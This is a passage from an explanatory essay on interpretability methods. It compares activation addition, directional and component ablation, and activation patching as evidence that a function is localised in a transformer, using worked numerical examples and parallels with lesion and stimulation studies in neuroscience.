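# Activation Addition and Ablation as Evidence That a Function Is Localised in a Neural Network

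## What do the two interventions do, and what does "localised" mean?

*Localisation* is the attempt to find which part of a trained neural network is responsible for some function, such as recalling a fact or keeping a polite tone. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs are good, and researchers have to work out afterwards which numbers do what. They usually test a guess by interfering with the network while it runs. They can add something to its internal activity to see whether the behaviour appears (*activation addition*), or remove something to see whether the behaviour fails (*ablation*). Neuroscientists have argued for far longer over a similar pair of methods, electrical stimulation and lesions.

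Researchers tend to use both methods to support the same kind of claim, such as "the model's formality sits at layer 12". "Sits at" can mean at least four things, and how much evidence the claim needs depends on which one is meant. Telling them apart requires knowing roughly how the network is built.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of *layers*. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. An *activation* is the vector the network computes at one layer and token position. A *site* is where a researcher intervenes, which can be a layer, a position, a component inside a layer, or a set of these.

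Each layer has two kinds of components. *Attention heads* move information between positions. A head gives a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, and adds the results in proportion to their weights. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, one per neuron, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and compresses the list back to the original length.

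What makes transformers convenient for this research is that the components add their outputs to the vector instead of replacing it. Write $h_\ell$ for the activation after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ for its value between the attention step and the MLP step. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

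This running total is usually called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Components "read" from it by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" to it by adding to it. Whatever a component writes stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it, so one component's output can affect any later component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) bases its map of the network's connections on this fact.

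The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a network that behaves identically. So researchers look for *directions*. A direction is a vector $r$ of length one, and the dot product $r \cdot h$ (multiply matching coordinates, then add) measures how much of an activation $h$ lies along it. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept such as formality corresponds to one direction, with $r \cdot h$ tracking how formal the text is. Barez and colleagues find support for a weak version, in which some concepts work this way, and substantial evidence that others do not. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, note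 that the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. On this view a network can hold more concepts than it has coordinates, with some interference between them.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Suppose a researcher wants a vector for formality of tone. She runs the model on a set $P$ of formal texts and a set $N$ of casual ones, records the activation at a chosen layer and position of each text, and subtracts one average from the other:

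$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} h(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} h(n).$$

This is a *difference-in-means* vector. It becomes a *steering vector* when she adds it to the activations of a running model.

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but three are enough for the arithmetic. Let two formal texts give (4, 2, 5) and (6, 0, 5), with average (5, 1, 5), and two casual texts give (1, 2, 1) and (3, 0, 1), with average (2, 1, 1). Then $v$ = (3, 0, 4). Now take a new prompt, a work email of middling tone, whose activation is $h$ = (1, 2, 3). Activation addition replaces $h$ with

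$$h + \alpha v,$$

where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$ the result is (4, 2, 7), and the later layers carry on from there as if nothing had happened.

For *directional ablation* she needs the same vector at length one. The length of $v$ is 5, so $r$ = (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the email has $r \cdot h$ = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0 units of formality. The operation replaces $h$ with

$$h - r(r \cdot h),$$

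which here is (1, 2, 3) − (1.8, 0, 2.4) = (−0.8, 2, 0.6). The new activation has exactly zero along $r$, and everything perpendicular to $r$ is as it was.

Addition and ablation affect information differently, although their formulas look like mirror images and *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats them as two settings of one steering function. Addition shifts every input by the same amount, so formal and casual texts remain as far apart along $r$ as before. Ablation removes each input's own component along $r$. It turns both of the averages above into (0.8, 1, −0.6), so nothing downstream can distinguish them. Subtracting the steering vector is different from ablation too. With $\alpha = -1$, the email ends up at −2.0 along $r$, well below the casual average of 2.0, whereas ablation stops at zero.

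The two methods also differ in where researchers apply them. They often add a direction at a single layer. If they ablated $r$ at only one layer, later components could write it back, so the common protocol removes $r$ at every layer and token position. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) does this with an axis for positive and negative emotion. The same $r$ can be used throughout because all layers share the residual stream, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes that a direction found at one layer can count as global. If ablating $r$ at every layer works, it localises the behaviour to a direction but not to any particular layer.

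*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) tested both interventions on a single concept, sentiment. The team derived a direction from short templated film reviews in five ways, including difference in means, clustering and a trained classifier. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the directions from difference in means and the classifier were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.99, where 1 is identical). The least similar pair of methods scored 0.73, and a random direction never scored above 0.03. When the team added increasingly negative multiples of the direction to the first layer, the model's continuations of a glowing review became steadily more hostile and stayed mostly coherent. When they removed the direction from every layer and position of a larger model, Pythia-2.8b, its accuracy at classifying real reviews fell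 from 100% to 62%, where chance is 50%. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

By 2016, researchers had added smiles to faces by shifting the internal vectors of image generators. Later work on language models searched for useful vectors with a separate classifier or by gradient descent. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) replaced the search with a subtraction. It took the activations for one prompt ("Love"), subtracted those for another ("Hate"), and added the difference back at one layer. In the same year, Li and colleagues independently developed inference-time intervention, which finds attention heads whose activity differs between true and false statements and adds vectors at those heads. Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues published in 2024, averages the difference over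 many prompt pairs. Braun (2025) tested this version in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

### Removing a component, and copying an activation

*Component ablation* targets a part of the architecture, such as a head, an MLP or sometimes a single neuron. The residual stream is a sum, so ablating a component means removing or replacing its term. Suppose the email's activation (1, 2, 3) is the sum of the token's starting vector (0, 1, 1), the output of an early MLP (0, −1, 0), and the output of a head in the next layer (1, 2, 2). Zero ablation removes the head's term. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output, say (0.5, 2, 1). Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another input, such as (0, 1, 1) from a text message.

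| What happens to $h$ = (1, 2, 3) | Result | Amount along $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 2, 3) | 3.0 |
| Activation addition, $\alpha = 1$ | (4, 2, 7) | 8.0 |
| Activation addition, $\alpha = -1$ | (−2, 2, −1) | −2.0 |
| Directional ablation | (−0.8, 2, 0.6) | 0 |
| Zero ablation of the head | (0, 0, 1) | 0.8 |
| Mean ablation of the head | (0.5, 2, 2) | 1.9 |
| Resample ablation of the head | (0, 1, 2) | 1.6 |

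Zero ablation of the head leaves 0.8 units of formality behind, because the starting vector supplied those. It also wipes out the 2 in the middle coordinate, which has nothing to do with formality and might matter for grammar. Directional ablation has the opposite profile: it takes out all the formality, whoever wrote it, and leaves the middle coordinate alone. (The choice among zero, mean and resampled values matters a good deal in practice. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, remark that zero has no special meaning for an activation.)

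Resample ablation is one form of *activation patching*, a more general technique that copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces the output of one MLP with the saved version, and checks whether the score for "Paris" has risen relative to that for "Rome". Repeating this for every MLP shows where the landmark matters. Patching only traces what differs between the two prompts, so patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would trace the language of the text and might miss the landmark entirely. Activations can be copied from an altered prompt's run into an intact one's (noising) or the reverse (denoising), and the two directions test different things.

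*Whole-state patching* copies the entire activation from the other run. Directional patching copies only the amount along $r$, replacing $h$ with $h - r(r \cdot h) + r(r \cdot h')$, where $h'$ is the activation from the other run. Directional patching therefore sets the amount along $r$ to a value the network produced for a real input. Addition does not guarantee this. In the email example above, it moved the activation to 8.0 along $r$, past the formal average of 7.0.

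### Four things "localised" can mean

The claim that formality sits at layer 12 could mean, at minimum, that layer 12 is a *control point*, a site where some edit changes the behaviour. The claim is true in this sense if adding $v$ there turns "hey, got a sec?" into "I would be grateful for a moment of your time". But many layers can meet this standard. Turner and colleagues tested a vector for the topic of weddings at different layers of GPT-2-XL. It worked at the first layer and became more effective up to layer 6, where more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector. Its effect then declined. These results don't show that weddings are located in every layer where the vector had an effect. Researchers also normally tune both layer and strength, so a report that steering works "at layer 12" often means that layer 12 gave the best result of the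 layers tested. Even then, the effect may hold only on average. Braun, summarising earlier tests, notes that steering does nothing on some inputs and has the opposite of the intended effect on others.

On a stronger reading, layer 12 is a *carrier*, meaning that its ordinary activity, without any intervention, holds the information that drives the behaviour. For formality, this would mean that a formal prompt produces a high value along $r$ at layer 12 and a casual prompt a low one, and that later layers produce "Dear Sir" or "hey" because of that value. Correlation can establish the first part, but testing the second requires swapping one naturally occurring value for another. Tigges and colleagues did this for sentiment in a group of nine heads in GPT-2 small that handles their film-review prompts. Patching the activity at the adjective and the verb along the sentiment direction alone reversed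 the model's prediction 58% of the time. Patching all the activity at the same positions reversed it 97% of the time, so the direction evidently carries much of the relevant information there but not all of it.

"Localised at" can also mean that the behaviour fails without the part, which makes the part a *required component*. Suppose removing a head in layer 12 leaves the model unable to hold a formal register. That head might be a carrier, or it might track who is addressing whom and give the same output for formal and casual letters. In the second case, the model needs the head even though it carries no formality signal. Conversely, if two heads each write the formality signal, both are carriers but neither is required. Heimersheim and Nanda mention "backup heads" that take over a task only after someone disables the head that normally performs it, so a function can survive the loss of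 that head.

The strongest reading is that layer 12 is the *unique site*, the only one that fills the stated role. The role must be specified, because being the only control point, the only carrier and the only required component are three separate claims. A successful intervention at layer 12 establishes none of them, because showing uniqueness requires testing all the other sites. Barez and colleagues argue that a direction that steers refusal, the tendency of a chat model to decline harmful requests, need not capture it uniquely or exhaustively, and that other structures with a causal role may remain unfound. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream will also often share a role, because what a component writes at layer 12 is still in the sum at layer 13 unless something has removed it.

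Carriers and required components are also control points, because changing what a carrier carries or deleting a required component changes the behaviour. But a control point need not be a carrier or a required component. Showing that adding $v$ at layer 12 makes the model formal establishes only the first claim, that layer 12 is a control point, and leaves the other three open.

### A direction is not a component

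"Localised" is also ambiguous about what kind of thing has a location. Activation addition and directional ablation act on directions. A direction, such as "the formality direction", is a place in the geometry of the residual stream, which many components write to and read from.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gives the exact reason. In GPT-2 small, the stream vector that reaches a layer is the sum of the token's starting vectors and every earlier component's output, all written in the same 768 dimensions. The amount along $r$ is therefore also a sum, $r \cdot h = \sum_c r \cdot \Delta_c$, where $\Delta_c$ is what source $c$ wrote. For the email above, 2.2 of the 3.0 units came from the head and 0.8 from the starting vector, but someone who knows only $r$ and the total cannot recover that split. Many parts of the network share the direction, so finding it does not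 reveal which part computes formality.

Wang's results include one localisation of each kind, both for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying the token that followed last time. He derived a two-dimensional subspace (a plane, where a direction is a line) from the weights of all the heads together, and deleting this subspace destroyed 82–96% of the ability in six models. He also grouped the heads by how strongly their outputs and inputs align, and ablating one such group destroyed 94.7% of in-context copying. The group is a specific set of heads, while the subspace is a code that those heads, and possibly many others, depend on.

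Splitting the total into its terms is easy with access to the model's weights, and it is a sensible next step after finding a direction. It identifies the components that write along $r$, but these may only pass on what other components computed. In the film-review prompts, Tigges and colleagues found two heads that write sentiment onto the word "movie" after reading it from the adjective and the verb earlier in the sentence. A measurement at "movie" would therefore identify those heads as the source of the sentiment, although they only relay it from the earlier words.

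Token positions are a third kind of place, and a direction can help identify which ones matter. In Pythia-2.8b, the same team removed the sentiment direction only at commas, and accuracy fell by 18 points, nearly half the 38-point drop from removing it everywhere. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with an average comma activation lowered accuracy by 19 points. Since the two drops are so close, little of what the commas contributed to this task can have lain outside that direction. This is a fairly precise localisation, to one direction at a set of positions, but it does not identify any head or MLP.

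## Why might producing a behaviour count for more than abolishing it?

Suppose a researcher ablates an attention head in layer 12 and finds that the model can no longer write a formal letter. The head may have supplied the formality, but the ablation could just as well have damaged some of the model's grammar, or its ability to write letters at all. A behaviour needs many parts to work at once, so damage in many places can stop it.

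Now suppose she leaves every component intact and adds a vector at layer 12. She asks the model to tell a friend that lunch is off, and it writes "I regret to inform you that I am obliged to cancel our engagement." Writing like that takes many consistent choices of vocabulary, syntax and tone. A random disturbance would more likely produce garbled text or no visible change. The vector therefore seems to have acted on some machinery for formal writing that the model already had.

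This *specificity argument* is the main reason for giving induction (producing a behaviour by intervening) more weight than ablation. The argument is strongest when the behaviour is intricate and out of place, like the note about lunch. If a disturbed network tends to produce the behaviour anyway, as it might with repeating a word or giving very short answers, induction has no real advantage.

### The argument as a ratio

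The *likelihood ratio* is a standard measure of how much a result should change someone's mind. It divides the probability of the result if a hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false:

$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{the site carries the function})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{the site does not carry it})}$$

"Carries" here means that the site is a carrier and not merely a control point. The researcher multiplies the prior odds of the hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 1 means that the result has no bearing on the question.

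Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that ablating a site that carries the function abolishes the behaviour 90% of the time, and that ablating another site abolishes it 45% of the time because general damage is common. A successful ablation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.45 = 2. Suppose also that adding a vector at a site that carries the function produces the behaviour only 60% of the time, because the vector or its strength is often wrong, and that adding one elsewhere produces it 2% of the time. A successful induction then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.02 = 30. If the researcher initially gave the site a 5% chance of carrying the function, a successful ablation alone would raise that to about 10%, and a successful induction alone would raise it to about 61%.

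| Result (illustrative numbers) | If the site is a carrier | If it is not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation abolishes the behaviour | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Ablation leaves it intact | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Addition produces the behaviour | 0.6 | 0.02 | 30 |
| Addition fails to produce it | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.41 |

The ranking reverses when the experiments fail, because a failed ablation divides the odds by about 5.5 and a failed addition by only about 2.5. So on these numbers, addition is better for supporting a site and ablation is better for ruling one out.

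The case for induction depends almost entirely on the 0.02. Raising the 0.6 to 1 would only increase the ratio from 30 to 50, but raising the 0.02 to 0.3 would reduce it to 2, the same as for ablation. The 2% is also a rate per attempt. If a researcher tries twenty vectors at one site and counts any success, the chance of at least one success at a site that isn't a carrier is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%, so the ratio is at most about 3. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but similar vectors will tend to succeed or fail together, so the true chance is probably lower. The 0.02 is a guess unless researchers measure the rate, which they can do by repeating the intervention at random sites.

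The ablation figure also depends on the test. If the researcher confirms that the ablated model still writes fluent casual letters, she has ruled out most kinds of general damage. If this stricter result, with formal letters gone and casual ones intact, has a probability of 0.7 at a carrier and 0.05 elsewhere, its likelihood ratio is 14. Much of induction's apparent advantage therefore comes from comparing a specific gain with an unspecific loss.

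Neuroscientists sometimes neglect the denominator too. In a brain-imaging example from Bernard (2020), region Z becomes active when someone feels fear, so a researcher concludes that activity in Z means fear. That conclusion would follow only if Z were rarely active at other times, which the observation doesn't show.

A site that does not carry a function may still be able to trigger it. Someone who presses random spots on the front of a house will almost never hear a chime, so a chime is excellent evidence that the spot she pressed is special, but the doorbell button does not contain the tune. Similarly, the specificity argument gives good reason to think it unlikely that the behaviour appeared by accident, but the site may only be connected to the part of the network that carries the function. Intervening on such a site may be nearly as likely to induce the behaviour as intervening on the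 carrier itself.

### What lesions and stimulation each license

Neuroscientists met these problems first, mostly while studying lost abilities. Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke linked particular impairments to local brain damage in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, Brenda Milner and colleagues studied H.M., who had lost most of his ability to form new memories after surgery on his medial temporal lobe, and inferred that the hippocampus was crucial for forming them. Genon, Reid and colleagues recount this history in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (2018) and note that lesions remain a benchmark for other methods because they link brain and behaviour causally.

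A lesion supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. If damage to structure X impairs process Y, then damaging X is enough to impair Y. But Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* that damage elsewhere might also impair Y, and amnesia can follow lesions outside the hippocampus. It is also not always clear which part of a lesion caused the impairment. Strokes follow the blood supply, so Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, distinguish the critical part of a lesion from tissue that happened to die with it. They add that apparently healthy tissue can malfunction because it is connected to the damaged area.

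Grobstein, whom Seghier and Price quote, argued from this last problem that losing a behaviour does not prove the removed tissue was necessary for it, since damage in one place can stop intact circuitry elsewhere from working. In Grobstein's view, a lesion proves something only when the behaviour survives, because the remaining tissue must then be sufficient to produce it. Seghier and Price think this is too strong. They say researchers can sometimes establish necessity, for instance when the link between lesion and symptom is stable over time and the same in everyone.

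Stimulation supports a different claim, that activity at a place can cause the behaviour. It does not show that such activity occurs when the animal behaves that way unprompted. Genon and colleagues argue that stimulation through the human skull gives better experimental control than lesions, since the researcher decides what to stimulate. They see its weakness as distance from everyday behaviour, because the tasks are artificial and the measure may be something like reaction time.

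### The command neuron

Biologists studying invertebrates made the clearest attempt to demand both kinds of evidence. They had found single neurons that set off a complete and often complicated act when stimulated, and had named them *command neurons*. In *The command neuron concept* (1978), Kupfermann and Weiss objected that the name implied a critical role in normal behaviour, while most researchers applied it based only on the response to stimulation.

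Kupfermann and Weiss's complaint came from their own work on a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia*. The neuron looked like an ideal candidate for a command neuron, with connections to many other cells. But Kupfermann and Weiss (1990) recalled in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* that stimulating it never produced any behaviour and seemed only to adjust activity already under way. Other groups then reported that the corresponding cell in related molluscs could evoke behaviour, and some researchers began to call these cells command neurons.

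Kupfermann and Weiss proposed that a command neuron must be both necessary and sufficient for starting a given behaviour, and they set out how to test this:

- record the neuron's activity while the animal responds naturally to a stimulus;
- remove the neuron and show that the stimulus no longer elicits the response;
- fire the neuron in its normal pattern and show that the complete response occurs.

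The words "in its normal pattern" matter most here because they exclude cases in which an experimenter drives a cell far harder than the animal ever does and gets a response that the cell doesn't ordinarily cause. A neuron that passes all the tests is a required component and very probably a carrier too. Kupfermann and Weiss suggested the term "command system" for cases where a group of neurons qualifies but no single neuron does.

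Few neurons have met the standard. The Neurocritic's *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (2018) reports three, one each in the lobster, *Aplysia* and the fruit fly *Drosophila*. Perhaps the standard is too strict, or perhaps a single cell seldom controls a behaviour. Either way, producing a behaviour by stimulating a cell had been a poor predictor of whether that cell would meet the standard.

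### A case where the methods agree

Studies of how monkeys judge motion have used nearly the same task and produced both agreeing and conflicting results. A monkey watches a patch of dots in which some percentage, the *coherence*, drift in one direction while the rest move at random. The monkey reports that direction by looking at one of two targets.

The middle temporal area (MT) contains neurons that respond to motion in a preferred direction. In *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) passed small currents through clusters of these neurons on half of the trials while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. The stimulation made the monkeys choose the neurons' preferred direction more often. For one monkey, a later analysis estimated that the effect was equivalent to adding 9.3 percentage points of coherence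 to the dots. Choosing between two options is much simpler than writing a formal letter, but the effect is still specific, because the choices shifted towards the stimulated neurons' preferred direction even though the current itself has no direction of motion.

Inactivation supports the same conclusion. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into MT in six sessions with two monkeys. Sensitivity to motion fell by 68.5%. In three sessions they also moved the dots to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons did not cover, and performance recovered. Drowsiness or general confusion is therefore an unlikely explanation for the drop. Fluent casual letters from the ablated language model would similarly make general damage an unlikely explanation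 for its change in behaviour.

### A case where they part

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) lies further along the route from seeing to acting. Many of its neurons fire when the monkey is about to look at a particular place, their *response field*, and fire faster as evidence for that choice builds up. Katz and colleagues found that LIP activity tracked the monkeys' choices more closely than MT activity did. On a scale where 0.5 means no relation, LIP neurons averaged 0.70 and MT neurons 0.54. From recordings alone, one would have concluded that the decision happens in LIP.

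Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, tested this at 24 sites, 12 in each of two monkeys. They placed one choice target inside the response field of the neurons at the electrode tip, and kept the dots and the other target outside it. On a random half of the trials, they applied a current of 10–20 microamps from the onset of motion until the eyes moved. The monkeys chose the target in the response field slightly more often, an effect equivalent to adding 2.1 points of motion coherence for one animal and 1.0 for the other. The bias went in this direction at 17 of the 24 sites, and the monkeys were slower to choose the opposite target at 23.

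Hanks and colleagues also ran trials with a single target and no decision to make. In these trials the current neither triggered an eye movement nor changed its timing, so they could discount a simple effect on the eye muscles. They concluded that LIP neurons have a causal role in forming the decision. Their model explains why stimulating LIP had a much smaller effect than stimulating MT. Extra activity in MT acts like extra evidence, which accumulates for as long as the monkey watches, whereas extra activity in LIP gives one side a fixed head start.

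Ten years later, Katz and colleagues silenced LIP in 21 sessions, again with two monkeys. Electrodes beside the injection confirmed that the neurons had gone quiet, in a region the team estimated at 2.5 millimetres in radius. Sensitivity fell by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant, and the monkeys showed no measurable bias towards either target. The drug evidently had an effect, because when the monkeys could freely choose between two remembered targets, they looked at the one on the affected side about 9% less often. But they could do the motion task without LIP, even though it was the area with the stronger relation to their choices.

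Multiplying the illustrative ratios for a successful induction and a failed ablation gives 30 × 0.18, or about 5, which still favours LIP. But neither ratio suits this case. Katz and colleagues suggested that the stimulation might have worked through connected areas, which would raise the 0.02. They also allowed that LIP might contribute alongside other areas able to do the same job, which would lower the 0.9. If such compensation lowered it to 0.5, the ratio for a failed ablation would be 0.5 / 0.55, or 0.91, making the failure very weak evidence against LIP.

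Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) found direct evidence of compensation in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They mapped the relevant neurons in four monkeys, found them spread over 6–10 millimetres from front to back, and inactivated about one and a half times the volume that Katz and colleagues had. This time the monkeys did become biased against targets on the affected side. In sessions with a clear bias, they were at first right about 60% of the time when the correct target was on that side and 80–100% of the time when it was on the other. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by 500, although the neurons stayed silent. Averaging over a long session could easily hide a temporary bias like this.

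This supports the view that the stimulation result was broadly right and the earlier inactivation result was misleading, but it leaves open what LIP's function is. Stimulation pushed choices towards one side of space and inactivation pushed them away from it. Both effects could occur if LIP directed attention to that side without weighing any evidence about motion. Jeurissen and colleagues compare the deficit to partial neglect of one side of space. One would most expect damage to a mechanism that accumulates evidence to reduce sensitivity, but they found no consistent reduction.

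Memory research has a similar conflict. According to *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, activating the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, can be sufficient for memory retrieval, although several studies had argued that retrieval does not need it. Researchers who relied on those loss-of-function studies might never have tried activating it.

### Why stimulation spreads

The suspicion that LIP stimulation worked through other areas comes from how electrical stimulation activates neurons. Hanks and colleagues estimated that their current directly excited neurons within about a tenth of a millimetre of the electrode tip. But a neuron that fires passes the signal on to every cell it connects to, and the researchers acknowledged that this indirect activation may widen the effect.

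Signals that travel forward along a neuron's output fibre, or *orthodromically*, don't weaken the argument. If LIP influences choices by driving the areas downstream of it, then a real cause would work by driving them too. *Antidromic* signals, which travel backwards, are the problem. An electrode can excite the end of a fibre whose cell body is in a distant area, and the impulse then travels back to that area and out along the fibre's other branches. Stimulating LIP may therefore in effect stimulate the frontal eye field too. Hanks and colleagues could not rule out that this caused some of their effect. Muscimol avoids one version of the problem because it acts on cell bodies and spares fibres that are only passing through.

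### Disputes over "necessary and sufficient"

Biologists were using the phrase "necessary and sufficient" long before Kupfermann and Weiss applied it to command neurons. Nature (2018) found it in the journal's own archives as far back as the nineteenth century, and estimated that about 3,500 papers a year across genetics, cell biology and neuroscience now use it. In logic, a condition is necessary and sufficient for an outcome when the outcome occurs if, and only if, the condition holds. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary*, argue that biologists misapply this idea and so draw wrong conclusions. A neuron whose firing starts a swimming movement is not strictly sufficient for swimming, which also takes motor neurons, muscles and a living animal.

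Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that geneticists have long used the phrase as shorthand for the results of different kinds of experiment, and that its formal meaning is irrelevant. This defence is fair among people who share the shorthand, but other readers may take "sufficient for the behaviour" to mean "what normally causes the behaviour", which the experiment did not test. According to an essay in The Transmitter, the Yoshiharas would substitute "indispensable and inducing". These words stay closer to what the experiments show, which is that a part is a required component or a control point.

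Others doubt the goal more than the wording. Genon and colleagues describe how brain mappers once hoped to combine lesions, as a test of necessity, with imaging, as a test of sufficiency. That hope faded as researchers recognised *degeneracy*, meaning that different brain systems can produce the same behaviour, so for some functions no area may be both necessary and sufficient. The Transmitter's essay recommends building a model of the whole process that gives rise to a behaviour, including all the ways to alter it. Lesions and stimulation would then test the model, and nobody would need to assign a function to a part.

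### Where the analogy fails

Someone who edits a neural network has advantages that no physiologist has. She can read every activation and set any of them to an exact value. Hanks and colleagues never knew how much their current had changed the firing of LIP neurons. For a rough calculation they assumed five extra spikes per second, a figure they inferred from work on MT. When a researcher moves an activation from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 2, 7), she knows precisely what she has done. Antidromic spread has no counterpart either: within one pass through a transformer, a change at layer 12 cannot alter anything at layer 11. (It can once the model has written a new token, because that token goes back in at the bottom.)

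A researcher studying a network can also repeat the same run with and without the intervention. Katz and colleagues had to compare sessions with the drug to separate sessions without it, and monkeys go on learning between sessions. A network with fixed weights does not learn from one run to the next, so the gradual recovery that Jeurissen and colleagues saw cannot occur, although later components can still make up for a loss within a single run. Hanks and colleagues had 24 sites, but a researcher can try the same intervention at thousands of sites in a network and measure how often an unrelated one produces the behaviour.

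But being able to set activity exactly also weakens the specificity argument. The current in the monkey experiments was a plain train of pulses with no information about motion, so if choices shifted towards a site's preferred direction, that information had to come from the tissue. A steering vector already contains the difference between formal and casual texts. When the model then writes formally, the specificity may have come from the vector, and layer 12 may only have passed it on.

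## Do addition and ablation test sufficiency and necessity?

Layer 12 may only have passed on what the steering vector supplied, so what a successful addition proves is unclear. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that ablation suggests necessity on a particular distribution of inputs and steering suggests sufficiency in a particular context. Without those qualifications, the usual claims that addition shows sufficiency and ablation shows necessity can both fail, even in a circuit with two inputs.

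### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

Activation patching has one version that tests necessity and another that tests sufficiency. Both need a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. *Noising* copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run. If this breaks the behaviour, the original activations were necessary to maintain it. *Denoising* copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run. If this brings the behaviour back, those activations were sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. The labels are easy to mix up, and the review by Bereska and Gavves links denoising to sufficiency in its main text but to necessity in a figure caption.

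Two small circuits show why the results can come apart. Let $a$ and $b$ be signals from two attention heads, each either 0 or 1 on ordinary inputs, and let an output of 1 mean that the model writes formally. An AND circuit needs both signals:

$$\text{output} = \max(0,\; a + b - 1).$$

An OR circuit needs only one of them:

$$\text{output} = \min(1,\; a + b).$$

Both signals are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt.

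| Starting values of $a$ and $b$ | Intervention on $a$ | AND output | OR output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (clean) | None | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 (clean) | Ablate (set to 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 (corrupted) | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 (corrupted) | Restore to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 (corrupted) | Add 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 (corrupted) | Add 2 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating $a$, which here is the same as noising it, breaks the AND circuit. Restoring $a$ doesn't repair that circuit, because $b$ is still 0, so $a$ is necessary but not sufficient. In the OR circuit, restoring $a$ brings the output back, but ablating $a$ makes no difference, because $b$ is still 1. Only noising one head at a time will therefore miss both inputs to an OR circuit, and only denoising one at a time will miss both inputs to an AND circuit.

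A component can also fail both tests and still contribute. Suppose three heads each send a signal and the output needs at least two of them. Ablating one head on the clean prompt leaves two signals, which is enough to produce the output, while restoring one head on the corrupted prompt gives only one signal, which is too few.

The results also depend on the value of $b$, even when the circuits stay the same. If the corrupted prompt changes only $a$ and leaves $b$ at 1, restoring $a$ repairs the AND circuit, and $a$ now looks sufficient. If $a$ is the only active signal on the clean prompt, ablating it breaks the OR circuit, and $a$ now looks necessary.

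### What addition can do that denoising cannot

Adding 1 to $a$ in the corrupted run has the same effect as restoring it, since 0 + 1 = 1. But if we add 2 while $b$ is 0, the AND circuit gives max(0, 2 + 0 − 1) = 1, so the behaviour appears even though one of its two required signals is absent. A researcher would conclude that $a$ is sufficient by itself, when the circuit also needs $b$ on every ordinary input. Denoising can't produce this error, because it only copies values the network has computed, and this network never computes a value of 2 for $a$.

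Because researchers tune the strength of a steering vector until the behaviour appears, they can easily end up in this range, as happened with the work email that a single addition pushed past the formal average. (Activations outside the natural range may also set off processes that ordinary inputs never do, which is a separate problem.)

Addition can also make a component that matters look irrelevant. The AND circuit needs $a$ to be 1, but that is only half of what it needs, so adding 1 to $a$ in the corrupted run has no effect. Someone who tried only modest strengths might conclude that $a$ plays no part in the behaviour.

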